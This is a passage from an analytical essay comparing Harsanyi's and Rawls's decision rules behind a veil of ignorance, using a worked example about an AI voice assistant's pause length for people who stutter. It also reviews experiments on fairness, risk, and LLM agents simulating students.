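These assumptions are weaker than those behind the veil, and they support a weaker conclusion because they don't determine how much weight each person gets. Each person's utilities are based on that person's own preferences among gambles, so the size of the units is arbitrary, and doubling every number on one person's scale has the same effect as doubling that person's weight. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts this criticism.

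In the worked case, if each fluent user has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of w, Short wins when w is below 0.72, Medium when it is between 0.72 and 9.9, and Long when it is above 9.9. So all three settings are compatible with the theorem. A company that cites the theorem to support Medium still has to explain why its users should count roughly equally.

The assumption about unanimous preferences is less safe than it looks because people can agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose fluent users want a new turn-taking model because they expect it to answer faster, and people who stutter want it because they expect it to wait longer. Everyone prefers the new model, but at least one group is probably wrong about how it will behave. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are the final authority on their own tastes but not on facts.

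### What the utilities measure

Sen and another economist, John Weymark, argue that Harsanyi's mathematics does not lead to utilitarianism even if all his axioms are true. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, whereas the woman's 60 for Medium reflects which gambles she would take. The 60 may mean that getting from Short to Medium really does five times as much for her as getting from Medium to Long, or just that she hates taking chances. Suppose that, on a better measure of how well her life goes, Medium is worth only 40 to her and to the others in her group. Medium's average then falls to 72.4, below Short's 73, so under the average rule the company should keep interrupting her.

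Rawls similarly objected that people's attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replies with the example of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The man must value $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as $5, and Harsanyi argues that this is because he badly needs a large sum and hardly misses a small one. On this view, his gambles show how much things matter to him. That is plausible for some gamblers, but others may still like or dislike risk for its own sake.

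Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity. People could say that Medium was better for the woman than Short, but they had no settled way to say how many times larger one improvement was than another. On her view, Harsanyi was making a vague word exact, not confusing well-being with something else, and the dispute with Sen and Weymark is mostly about words. Even if she is right, a company has to choose one measure, and a survey about gambles might produce a 60 where a survey of ratings produces a 40.

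Two observers can also agree about every individual's preferences among gambles and still compare people differently. Harsanyi thinks they would make the same comparisons if they knew enough. He argues that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so if the engineer had the woman's biology and life history, the engineer would also have her utilities. Mongin answers that this would at most lead observers to make the same predictions. He adapts La Fontaine's fable of a rich, worried banker and a poor, light-hearted shoemaker. Each man may understand both lives perfectly and still rather be the other, so knowing how satisfied each man is does not settle which of them an observer should want to be.

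Without that agreement, each observer has her own average. Suppose one of the engineer's colleagues thinks the stakes for people who stutter are half as large as the engineer does. He puts Long at 70, Medium at 65 and Short at 40. His numbers fit the woman's gambles as well as the engineer's do, because the step from Short to Medium is still five times the step from Medium to Long. But his average is 76 for Short and 74.9 for Medium, so he picks Short, even though he has respected everyone's preferences and given himself an equal chance of being anyone.

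### Equal chances and fair chances

An observer who knows nothing about who she will be has no obvious reason to treat every possibility as equally likely. Doing so follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided, as happened when the engineer's colleague split one group into two. Mongin suggests letting the observer use whatever probabilities she believes. The result is still a sum, but it usually weights people unequally.

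Harsanyi's second defence of equal chances is that they express the moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight. Mongin does not dispute the principle, but he objects that an argument for weighting people equally proves little if equal weights are one of its premises.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's approach ignores fairness. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) restates the objection for an observer behind a veil. Suppose the company can tune its assistant to the speech of only one of two customers, which would raise that customer's utility from 10 to 60 and leave the other's at 10. It could choose the customer whose name comes first in the alphabet, or toss a coin. An observer with an even chance of being either customer has an expected utility of 35 in both cases, so Harsanyi's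 rule is indifferent. Diamond thought a fair-minded person might prefer the coin because it gives both people a chance.

Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make things fairer. Even if they do, he argued, the "great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given each child an equal chance of being each individual. Grant and colleagues think the real disagreement is whether an imaginary chance of having been someone else is worth as much as a real chance in one's own life. A customer called Zimmerman may reasonably say that the imaginary chance is worth less.

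If the observer can treat the two kinds of chance differently, the remaining axioms allow her to apply a nonlinear function to each person's expected utility before she averages. If she uses the square root, for example, the alphabet scores (√60 + √10)/2, or about 5.5, and the coin scores √35, or about 5.9, so she prefers the coin.

Diamond's example also conflicts with the aggregation theorem's independence axiom. If tuning for one customer is exactly as good as tuning for the other, independence implies that a coin toss between them can't be better than either. Harsanyi answered that people who act for society should follow, "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs (as quoted in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, 2023). Sen replied that he did not believe a higher standard meant following the independence axiom.

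### Rawls's case for the worst-off rule

Maximin judges each arrangement by how its worst-off members do. Rawls thought this rule suited choosers who have no sound basis for probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and face some alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. He considered this situation unusual and did not recommend maximin for ordinary risks.

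The lowest utilities in the worked case are 10 for Short, 60 for Medium and 65 for Long, so the worst-off rule picks Long. Fluent users are the ones who get 65 under Long. The rule does not favor any particular group, and if fluent users disliked waiting a little more than they do, so that Long gave them less than 60, it would pick Medium.

Rawls's rule needs less information than Harsanyi's, as the comparison in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) brings out. The choosers must judge who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. The engineer and her colleague disagree about the size of the stakes, but under the worst-off rule both would reject Short. She would pick Long. He would have a tie between Medium and Long, because by his numbers someone who stutters does exactly as well with Medium as a fluent user does with Long. (Rawls himself would compare people's primary goods and not their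 utilities.)

Harsanyi argues that the choosers can't avoid using probabilities. Suppose a woman can choose between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Harsanyi infers that she thinks the result she bets on is at least as likely as the other. By the same reasoning, a chooser who follows maximin acts as if she were almost certain to end up worst off, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that.

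The inference assumes that all of a person's choices fit a single set of probabilities. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a case where they may not. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on an urn with an unknown mixture of the two, whether red or black wins the prize. No single estimate of the mixture explains preferring the first urn in both cases. Harsanyi would call these people irrational, but someone who finds their caution sensible need not accept that Rawls's choosers are using a probability without knowing it.

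Harsanyi's better-known objection to maximin is about the choices it leads to. In his example, a New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that he would have to fly to. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules it out, however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, someone who followed maximin could never cross a street. Rawls could agree, because he wanted maximin only where his special conditions hold. Harsanyi replies that maximin is reasonable only where maximising expected utility would do about as well.

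Rawls's conditions give some reason to reject Short, but little reason to choose Long over Medium. A utility of 10 might be an outcome that nobody could accept. But 60 is not obviously intolerable, and fluent users might care a good deal about falling from 76 to 65.

Harsanyi also gives examples about what people owe each other. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one of whom also has terminal cancer. The worst-off rule gives the drug to the cancer patient, who would gain a few months, and lets the other die. In another, a society can either teach higher mathematics to a gifted student or train a person with a severe cognitive disability, who would gain very little. The rule requires the society to train the person with the disability.

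Rawls replied in 1974 that he had not meant the rule for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. By that standard, the length of a pause may also be too small a matter for the rule. The reply is weaker against Harsanyi's largest example, in which a society denies some of its most brilliant members any higher education to pay for a treatment that helps one disabled person very slightly.

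Harsanyi stipulates that the training would bring "trivial improvements", such as learning to tie one's shoelaces. A real chooser would have to find out what such improvements are worth, and someone who has never needed help to get dressed would have trouble guessing. If the guess is too low, the average rule will go wrong in the cases where Harsanyi thinks it does best.

Rawls also wants the choosers to adopt only principles they could keep to once they know their positions. He doubts that people can sincerely promise to accept a much worse life because others gain more from the arrangement. Harsanyi argues that the worst-off rule faces the same objection, because anyone except the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor had voted away, say, a life-saving drug.

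One way to compare such complaints is to measure how many points each person loses by not getting their favourite setting. People who need more time lose 60 points under Short, and fluent users lose 15 under Long. The largest loss under Medium is 10. So a concern for what people can live with rules out Short, but it supports Medium over Long.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is closer to Rawls than to Harsanyi. It denies that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and it proposes that the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, instead of having one system maximise everybody's combined preferences. However, real negotiators know their positions, so 90% of the assistant's users would already know that they prefer Short.

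### Floors and cautious averages

*What is the general Welfare?* reports that critics have asked how Harsanyi or Rawls could know that all rational people would accept his rule. At least in the laboratory, many people choose a rule somewhere between the two.

The floor rule, one such compromise, picks the setting with the highest average among those that leave nobody below a set minimum. A floor of 50 excludes Short, and Medium then beats Long by 74.4 to 65.5. Medium also wins without a floor, so the floor would change the result only if the smaller group shrank. If that group were 1% of users, the average rule would pick Short over Medium by 79.3 to 75.8, but the floor rule would still pick Medium.

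Someone has to choose the floor, and the choice can change the result. Here, any floor above 10 and up to 60 gives Medium, a higher floor up to 65 gives Long, and no setting satisfies a floor above 65. Rawls suspected that people who set a minimum by intuition may be following the worst-off rule without noticing. The floor rule also treats losses very differently on either side of the floor. No gain to other people can justify letting someone fall just below it, but the losses of someone who stays just above it count like anyone else's.

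A company may find it easier to state the floor using something it can measure. For example, it could require that the system cut off no more than 5% of any group's requests. The threshold that Lea and colleagues set from the speech of people with mild stutters would just meet that limit, at 4.9%. But that figure combines 41 people, and some of them could still be well below the floor.

A cautious average gives extra weight to low utilities without giving them absolute priority. The chooser replaces each utility with a number that rises more slowly as the utility grows, such as its logarithm, and then averages. With logarithms, going from 10 to 20 counts as much as going from 40 to 80. This is a case of the curved average that Grant and colleagues derive. In the worked case, Medium scores highest at 4.31, followed by Long at 4.18 and Short at 4.17.

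A more sharply curved function moves the choice towards the worst-off rule, but slowly. Economists measure this curvature as relative risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithm. With the smaller group at 10%, a chooser would need a relative risk aversion of about 28 before she preferred Long to Medium.

Harsanyi would object that this counts caution twice, since utilities based on people's choices between gambles already include their dislike of risk. His axioms forbid it. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* shows that in a simple society where each person owns some money, the aggregation theorem makes society exactly as cautious as its members, and treats this as a weakness. Someone who decides for other people may reasonably take fewer risks than they would for themselves. The logarithm makes most sense if the numbers in the table measure something other than choices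 between gambles, such as how well the assistant works for each person.

### Insurance against disability

In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed basing what society owes disabled people on the insurance people would have bought if they had equal wealth, knew how common each disability was, and all faced the same risk of it. Society would pay compensation at the level of cover the average person would buy, and fund it through taxes instead of premiums. Unlike people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the people Dworkin imagines know their own values and the odds. He does not try to make disabled people as well off as everyone else, because no amount of money could do that for some disabilities, and a society that tried would have nothing left for anything else.

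A longer pause works like insurance against not being fluent. Someone who moves from Short to Medium loses 4 points if she turns out to be fluent and gains 50 if she does not. At a 10% risk of not being fluent, her expected loss is 3.6 points and her expected gain is 5, so the move is worthwhile. Moving from Medium to Long loses her another 11 points if she is fluent and gains her only another 10 if she is not. At the same risk, the expected loss is 9.9 points and the expected gain is 1, so hardly anyone would choose Long over Medium.

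Insurance can also work against disabled people. In the earlier example based on Sen's argument, two people's total utility was highest when the disabled person got only 20 of their combined 100 units of income. Someone with an even chance of being either person would therefore choose insurance that leaves her with 80 units if she is not disabled and 20 if she is. The economist John Roemer raised this kind of objection to Dworkin's scheme in the 1980s. The scheme works better when money helps a disabled person more than it helps others, as when it buys a man a speech device that lets him hold a conversation.

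### One person's chance of needing a longer pause

The engineer can also set aside the veil and ask which setting she would want for herself, given that she may not always speak fluently. Let p be the share of her future use of the assistant during which she will need more time. Short is worth 80(1 − p) + 10p to her, and Medium is worth 76(1 − p) + 60p. Medium is better when 50p > 4(1 − p), so when p exceeds 4/54, or about 7.4%. If she is cautious and averages logarithms of the values instead, this threshold falls to about 2.8%. Long is better than Medium only when p exceeds 11/21, or about 52% (about 50% with logarithms).

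The arithmetic is the same behind the veil, where p is the smaller group's share of everyone who counts.

| Rule | Smaller group 1% | 5% | 10% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rule | Short | Short | Medium | Long |
| Average of logarithms | Short | Medium | Medium | Long |
| Floor of 50 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Long |
| Worst-off rule | Long | Long | Long | Long |

If a group makes up 1% of users, the average rule picks Medium only if each member gains more than 99 times what each user outside the group loses. Fluent users lose 4 points, so each member would have to gain more than 396 points, far beyond anything in the worked case. People with rare needs therefore can't count on the average rule to protect them when doing so would slightly inconvenience everyone else.

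The engineer should multiply her lifetime chance of disability by the share of her years using the assistant that it would affect before putting it into the formula. Suppose she has a one-in-five chance of developing a condition that slows her speech, and it would affect the last 5 of her 50 years using the assistant. Then p is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, which is too low for her to prefer Medium even if she is cautious. With the same timing, she would need a lifetime chance of about 74% to prefer Medium, or about 28% with logarithms. She also can't use the World Health Organization's figure of 16% for p, because it counts people who have any significant disability now, and many of those disabilities don't affect speech.

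She won't know p exactly, but she may not need to. If every figure she finds plausible is below 7.4%, the average favours Short whichever one is correct. If 2% and 16% seem equally likely, an expected-utility chooser uses the midpoint, 9%, and picks Medium.

The selfish case for Medium is weaker still if she can change the setting later, because she could use Short now and switch if her speech changes. The case is strongest for choices that are hard to reverse, such as how to train a model that has no pause setting. A colleague with early Parkinson's disease might reasonably put his own p far above 7.4%, and the two of them would then have selfish reasons to want different settings for the same assistant.

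## What people choose in experiments when their position is hidden

Harsanyi and Rawls each claimed to know what a rational person would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Psychologists and economists have tested what people choose in similar situations, often by asking them to divide a benefit before they learn which share is theirs. The results can't establish which rule is right, because a popular rule can still be a bad one. But a company that wants its engineers to use the veil needs to know whether hiding their positions would change their choices, and whether they would stand by those choices afterwards.

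### An AI assistant in a harvesting game

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in the United Kingdom. Each participant joined a group of four players who earned money by harvesting trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse. An AI assistant could add to the players' harvests, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. Under one principle, it helped the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Under the other, it collected as many trees as possible by helping the players with dense fields, where its help produced more.

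Some participants knew their field when they chose, while those behind the veil learned it only after choosing. The other three players were computer bots, although in four of the studies the researchers told participants that the bots were people.

| Study | Recruits | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
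| 2 | 890 | Larger sample, with the analysis planned in advance | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested trees in a real-time video game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | The principles had no verbal description | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, if 50% of the people who knew their field chose that principle, 72% would choose it behind the veil. The estimate of 9.3 from study 1 is very imprecise, so the two large studies better indicate the size of the effect.

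In study 5, participants saw the same bar charts of who would get what, but the researchers called the principles only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil had no significant effect in this study, which was small but about as large as studies 1 and 4, where it did have one. Gabriel and McKee (2023) write in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for the website of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that the pattern emerged in all five versions of the game. The paper's own result for study 5 doesn't support that.

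The wording therefore seems to affect what people choose. In the other studies, one description drew attention to disadvantaged people and the other only to trees. A company could influence its engineers in the same way, since they might choose differently if the options were called "the fast setting" and "the setting that lets people who stutter finish" instead of "Short" and "Medium".

### Keeping the choice once the veil lifts

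Weidinger and colleagues tested Rawls's requirement that people can keep to their principles after learning their positions. After the round, they gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had helped them but would no longer do so. For example, someone who had chosen to help the worst-off and then received a sparse field might now have a dense one, and would earn more by switching.

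In study 2, 66% of the people in that situation who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil made people more likely to repeat their choice in studies 1 to 3, but had no significant effect in studies 4 and 5.

Part of the gap between 66% and 30% may come from who chose the principle. People who knew they had a sparse field could choose to help the worst-off out of self-interest, and would switch for the same reason when they got a dense field. Nobody behind the veil could choose this way. The veil may have filtered out selfish supporters of the principle without making anyone more committed to it.

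People kept to the other principle, the largest total harvest, much less often. Of those who had chosen it and then faced a sparse field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept to it. This fits Rawls's view of what people can sincerely promise. A player with a dense field can do well without the assistant's help, but a player with a sparse field who gives it up is left with very little. In the worked case, a fluent user would lose 4 points by keeping to Medium instead of Short, while someone who stutters would lose 50 by keeping to Short instead of Medium.

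The second round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to a principle. Even so, about a third of the veil group stopped choosing to help the worst-off when doing so would have put them at a disadvantage.

### Fairness or caution

A participant behind the veil might help the worst-off because it seems fair, or because she is afraid of getting the sparsest field herself. Which motive is stronger matters to small groups. An engineer who chooses Medium as insurance may lose interest when she learns that only 1% of users need it, but one who thinks it unfair to keep interrupting people may still want it.

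Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about risk and asked them, "Why did you choose this principle?" Two annotators, who did not know which participants had been behind the veil, marked the answers that mentioned fairness or equality. In study 1, mentions of fairness explained 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk explained 6.5%, and political views at most 2.5%.

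These figures are weaker evidence for fairness than they look. Participants gave their reasons only after choosing and seeing the results of the round, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons, and it is easy to call helping the most disadvantaged players fair. One participant said that, without knowing which field they would get, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." That answer mentions fairness, but it starts from uncertainty about the participant's own field. A general risk questionnaire is also likely to predict a particular choice less well than a person's own account of it. In study 5, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often but were not significantly more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off.

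Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, measured caution more directly. University students in Mannheim, Germany, divided 12 units of money between two positions. They could move units from the first position to the second, but half of what they moved was lost, so the only equal division was 4 and 4. In one version, the student knew that she held the first position and another student held the second. In the veil version, she had an even chance of holding either position, and another student held the remaining one. In the third version, she had the same even chance, but nobody received the other share. Caution could affect choices equally in the last two versions, but of those two, only the veil version could also reflect concern for another person.

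Students who knew their position moved 1.6 units on average. They moved 3.5 behind the veil and 3.1 when only their own money was at stake, so most of the apparent generosity behind the veil could have been people protecting themselves against a bad outcome. Men moved almost the same amount in these two versions (2.8 and 2.7). Women moved 5.0 units behind the veil and 3.7 when only their own money was at stake, which suggests that many of them also cared about equality. Only 40 women took part in the veil version, so the difference between the sexes needs more evidence.

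In Study 4 of the harvesting game, as in Hörisch's third version, participants knew that no other person could benefit. The veil still made them more likely to choose the principle that favoured sparse fields. Some mentioned fairness anyway, which surprised Weidinger and colleagues. People may apply fairness out of habit even where it helps nobody, or they may use the word "fair" for a choice that protects themselves.

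### When the choice is about lives

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seemingly opposite results from seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Participants' choices moved towards the greatest total good, as Harsanyi would have expected.

In one experiment, a self-driving car must either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. Participants first imagined that they had a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger and a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian, and said what they would want the car to do. They then judged the case without the veil of ignorance, and were more willing to sacrifice the passenger than people who had done the same exercise with the chances reversed. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma and in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity.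 They argue that impartial thinking caused the shifts, because neither reasoning about probabilities nor simply imagining other people's perspectives could explain them.

Different payoffs explain much of the apparent conflict with the harvesting game. Somebody dies whatever the car does, so the worst outcome is the same and the worst-off rule doesn't favor either option. Saving nine people instead of one is then the obvious choice. In the harvesting game, the assistant can improve the worst position, but doing so lowers the total somewhat. A cautious person could therefore choose to save the nine pedestrians and to help the player with the sparsest field without being inconsistent.

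People may also treat harms differently from benefits. In *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, which did not use a veil, participants mostly kept to equality when dividing benefits. They shifted considerably towards the best total only when an equal division would have caused the most harm. The same pattern behind a veil would lead people to favour equality in the experiments about trees, which are a benefit, and the best total in the experiments about deaths, which are a harm.

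During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues tested a dilemma about a hospital's last ventilator (*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*). A 65-year-old has arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants who first imagined an even chance of being either patient became more willing to save the younger one. The effect was especially large among older participants, who had opposed favouring the young and now supported it. The researchers found this in a study of 414 people and again in one of 1,276.

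This is good evidence that the veil can counter self-interest, but it doesn't help decide between Harsanyi and Rawls, because both of their rules favour saving the younger patient. The two patients live to 80 and 65 if the younger one gets the ventilator, and to 80 and 25 if the older one does. Saving the younger patient therefore gives a higher average lifespan, which is Harsanyi's criterion, and a longer life for whoever dies youngest, which is Rawls's.

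The same reasoning can disadvantage disabled people. Suppose both patients are 25, and one has a disability that will shorten her life to 50. A chooser who has an even chance of being either patient and wants the longest expected life will give the ventilator to the patient without the disability. The worst-off rule doesn't protect the disabled patient either, because someone dies at 25 whoever gets the ventilator. As in Sen's example about income, a perfectly impartial person can still choose against someone because she is disabled.

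In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) also studied self-driving cars, but added a third option designed to represent the worst-off rule. They compared two kinds of veil. Behind the thick veil, participants knew nothing about themselves or the others in the accident. Behind the thin veil, they knew something about the people involved but not which of them they were. Finally, the researchers told them whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian. The veils affected participants' judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received information. Participants also became less willing to choose the greatest good when their own life was at stake.

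The effect of order is a reason for the engineer to be cautious, because she already knows her position and can only pretend not to. Participants in the harvesting game really didn't know which field they would get. Her situation is closer to Huang's experiments, where people only imagined not knowing their position, although doing so still changed their later judgements.

Bruno and colleagues also repeat the objection to Huang's car experiment that someone with a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian has a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. Harsanyi would see nothing wrong with this, because his observer has an equal chance of being each person. Later experiments by Martin, Kusev and colleagues gave participants an even chance of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians. This removes the selfish reason, but it also gives one passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together.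 Participants were still more likely than people who saw only the passenger's perspective to favour saving the larger number. The designer of such an experiment has to decide how much group sizes should count, as the company does when it decides what its choosers may know.

### More than two options

When people can choose between only two options, their choice may be misleading about which rule they follow. Suppose the company offers its engineers only Short and Long. With the smaller group at 10%, Short is best under the average rule, but Long is best under the worst-off rule, a floor of 50 and the average of logarithms. If most people chose Long, that would therefore be weak evidence that they follow the worst-off rule, and many of them might have preferred Medium. The harvesting game has the same limitation, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest adding a principle that combines a guaranteed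 minimum with a high total.

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had already offered people a choice like this. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes how 34 groups of five students considered four principles for distributing income: the highest minimum, the highest average, the highest average with a floor, and the highest average with a limit on inequality. The students practised individually for real money and then discussed the principles as a group. Each group had to agree unanimously on one principle to determine its members' pay, without knowing in advance what distributions of income they would face.

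Twenty-three groups chose the floor rule, which maximizes the average while guaranteeing a minimum. One group chose to maximize the minimum, one chose to maximize the average with no floor, and seven failed to agree. The need for unanimity may have helped the floor rule, because it is an obvious compromise between people who care most about the average and people who care most about the minimum. Its popularity in these groups therefore doesn't show that most of the students would have chosen it on their own.

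Individual choices also tend to fall between the extremes when people have more options. In Hörisch's veil-of-ignorance experiment, 13.7% of students chose complete equality, 27.5% chose the largest total, and about 59% chose neither. Someone who maximized the average logarithm of the money would have moved 6 units to the second position, and someone who followed the worst-off rule would have moved 8. The students moved 3.5 units on average, which was more cautious than Harsanyi's rule applied to the money but well below either figure.

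Support for the worst-off rule varies a lot with the method. Hörisch reports that about 20% of people made choices compatible with it in two other experiments with real payments, one of them in India. In a 1993 study by Mitchell and colleagues, between 65% and 83% did, but their choices did not affect anyone's pay. People may find it easier to favour the worst-off when no money is at stake, although these studies also differed in other ways.

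### AI agents in place of people

A company might prefer to ask AI agents what people would choose behind the veil, since that is faster than recruiting people. Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of agents built on large language models. They told the agents to act as university students, gave them symbolic payoffs and had them discuss the principles in turn. They then changed the models and the language of the agents' personas.

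| Principle agreed on | Students (34 groups) | AI agents, main test (33 groups) | Chinese models (33 groups) | US models (33 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a floor | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In the main test, the agents chose the same principle as most of the students, and did so more often. With Chinese models, however, the worst-off rule was almost as popular as the floor rule, although only one group of students had chosen it. The results also varied by language. The floor rule won in 30 of 34 groups with English personas, 27 of 34 with Mandarin ones and 17 of 34 with Spanish ones. Fifteen of the Spanish groups failed to agree.

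The other tests show that changing the model or translating the instructions could change the result, so a company that ran only the main test could too easily conclude that agents were a good substitute for people. The original experiment is also famous, so the models may have learned about its result in training. If so, a match would be poor evidence that they can predict what people would choose in a new situation, such as deciding how long a voice assistant should pause.

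### From sparse fields to disabilities

None of these experiments gave participants a chance of becoming disabled. The closest equivalent in the harvesting game was having a field with few trees, which differs from having a disability in ways that limit what a company can learn from the game.

The samples probably included few people with unusual needs. Participants in the harvesting studies needed at least 200 completed studies on the same platform and an approval rate of at least 95%. The researchers also excluded 407 recruits, about one in six, who failed a test of whether they understood the principles. These are sensible precautions against careless answers, but they also favour people who find online surveys easy to use.

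All the participants also lived in one country. Weidinger and colleagues call for comparisons between cultures, though they note that earlier veil experiments gave fairly stable results across countries. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 839 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China to imagine a medical, financial or educational setting and choose between pairs of AI systems that differed in several traits. A larger veil experiment could use a similar design and offer participants more realistic options than two principles.

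Bad positions were also common in the harvesting game. With four players, everyone behind the veil had a one-in-four chance of getting the sparsest field, far above the 7.4% at which a self-interested chooser in the worked case starts to prefer Medium. Hörisch's students had an even chance of the worse position. These results don't show what people would choose if only one person in a hundred were in the worst position. Huang's car scenario is closer to that, with one passenger and nine pedestrians, but the larger group stood to lose their lives rather than a few tenths of a second.

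In the third harvesting study, participants used a keyboard to steer a figure around their field, so their harvest depended on skill as well as on the number of trees. Someone with a dense field could therefore harvest the least in the group. The assistant would not help that player even when it followed the principle of helping the worst-off, because it judged disadvantage by people's fields, not their harvests. Weidinger and colleagues tested whether people kept their choice, and excluded 421 participants from that test because harvests had not followed the expected order. The mismatch was noise for their purposes, but it is very close to Sen's objection to Rawls, since a player who cannot use a keyboard quickly may have plenty of trees and still be the worst off.

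Finally, everyone in the game wanted more trees, so they didn't have to imagine having different needs. A bar chart or video also showed them roughly what each principle would do for each field. The engineer has no such chart, so she has to estimate how well Short works for someone who stutters. In the worked case the true figure is 10. If she guesses anything above 24, the average rule will pick Short, even if she is impartial and knows exactly how many people stutter.

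## Learning the preferences of people with unusual needs

An engineer who wants to know what Short is like for someone who stutters can imagine it or ask people who know. Imagining takes less effort, and the veil of ignorance seems to require it. Harsanyi's observer has to form extended preferences, taking on other people's tastes along with their circumstances. But the engineer's guess has to be fairly accurate.

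Her 14-point margin for error in the worked case shrinks quickly as the smaller group's share of users falls. If that share is p and she overestimates the value of Short to that group by more than 54 − 4/p points, the winner changes from Medium to Short. At 8%, the margin is only 4 points. An error that raises or lowers her guess for every setting equally doesn't change the winner, because only the differences between settings affect the choice.

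### Guessing what welfare claimants want

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested how well people make guesses of this kind. They asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, including both benefit claimants and non-claimants, about using AI to decide claims for welfare benefits. In most of the scenarios, the AI was faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more claims. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer from their own position or from the other group's, then compared the guesses with the answers that group gave for itself.

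The first study had 987 participants, who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claimants. Each participant rated 36 combinations, in which the AI cut 1 to 6 weeks from an eight-week wait and made 5% to 30% more false rejections. Ratings ran from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program"). People answering for themselves accepted about 2.4 percentage points of extra false rejections for each week saved. Claimants' ratings were lower than non-claimants' for every combination, by 5.9 points on average. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants gave ratings 6.4 points too high.

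These two figures suggest that the non-claimants did not adjust for the difference between the groups. When they imagined being claimants, they accepted AI about as readily as other non-claimants did when answering for themselves. Claimants, in turn, underestimated non-claimants' acceptance by 4.8 points, but there were few claimants and the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 9.2).

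The second study included 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom claimed a benefit called Universal Credit. This time, participants earned an extra £0.03 for each guess about the other group that came within 5 points of that group's average answer. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' acceptance by 4.2 points (2.6 to 5.7). The real gap between the groups was 5.7 points, so non-claimants allowed for only about a quarter of it. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were 0.9 points too low, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

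Some of the UK non-claimants had claimed other benefits in the past, knew current claimants, or thought they might soon claim themselves. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that any of this made their guesses more accurate. The check was exploratory and could have missed a small effect, but it gives some reason to doubt that people who are unsure about their own future will understand others better as a result. An engineer who expects to need a longer pause one day has a selfish reason to care about its length, but she may be no better at judging what length is right.

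In the third study, 800 people in the US chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about it. But claimants misjudged how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants by a similar amount. The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them therefore comes mainly from the UK study. Such a difference would make sense, since people with less power have more reason to learn how the powerful think. For example, a woman who stutters has spent her life in conversations where fluent speakers set the pace, while a fluent engineer may never have thought about the moments when a stutter stops someone from getting a word out.

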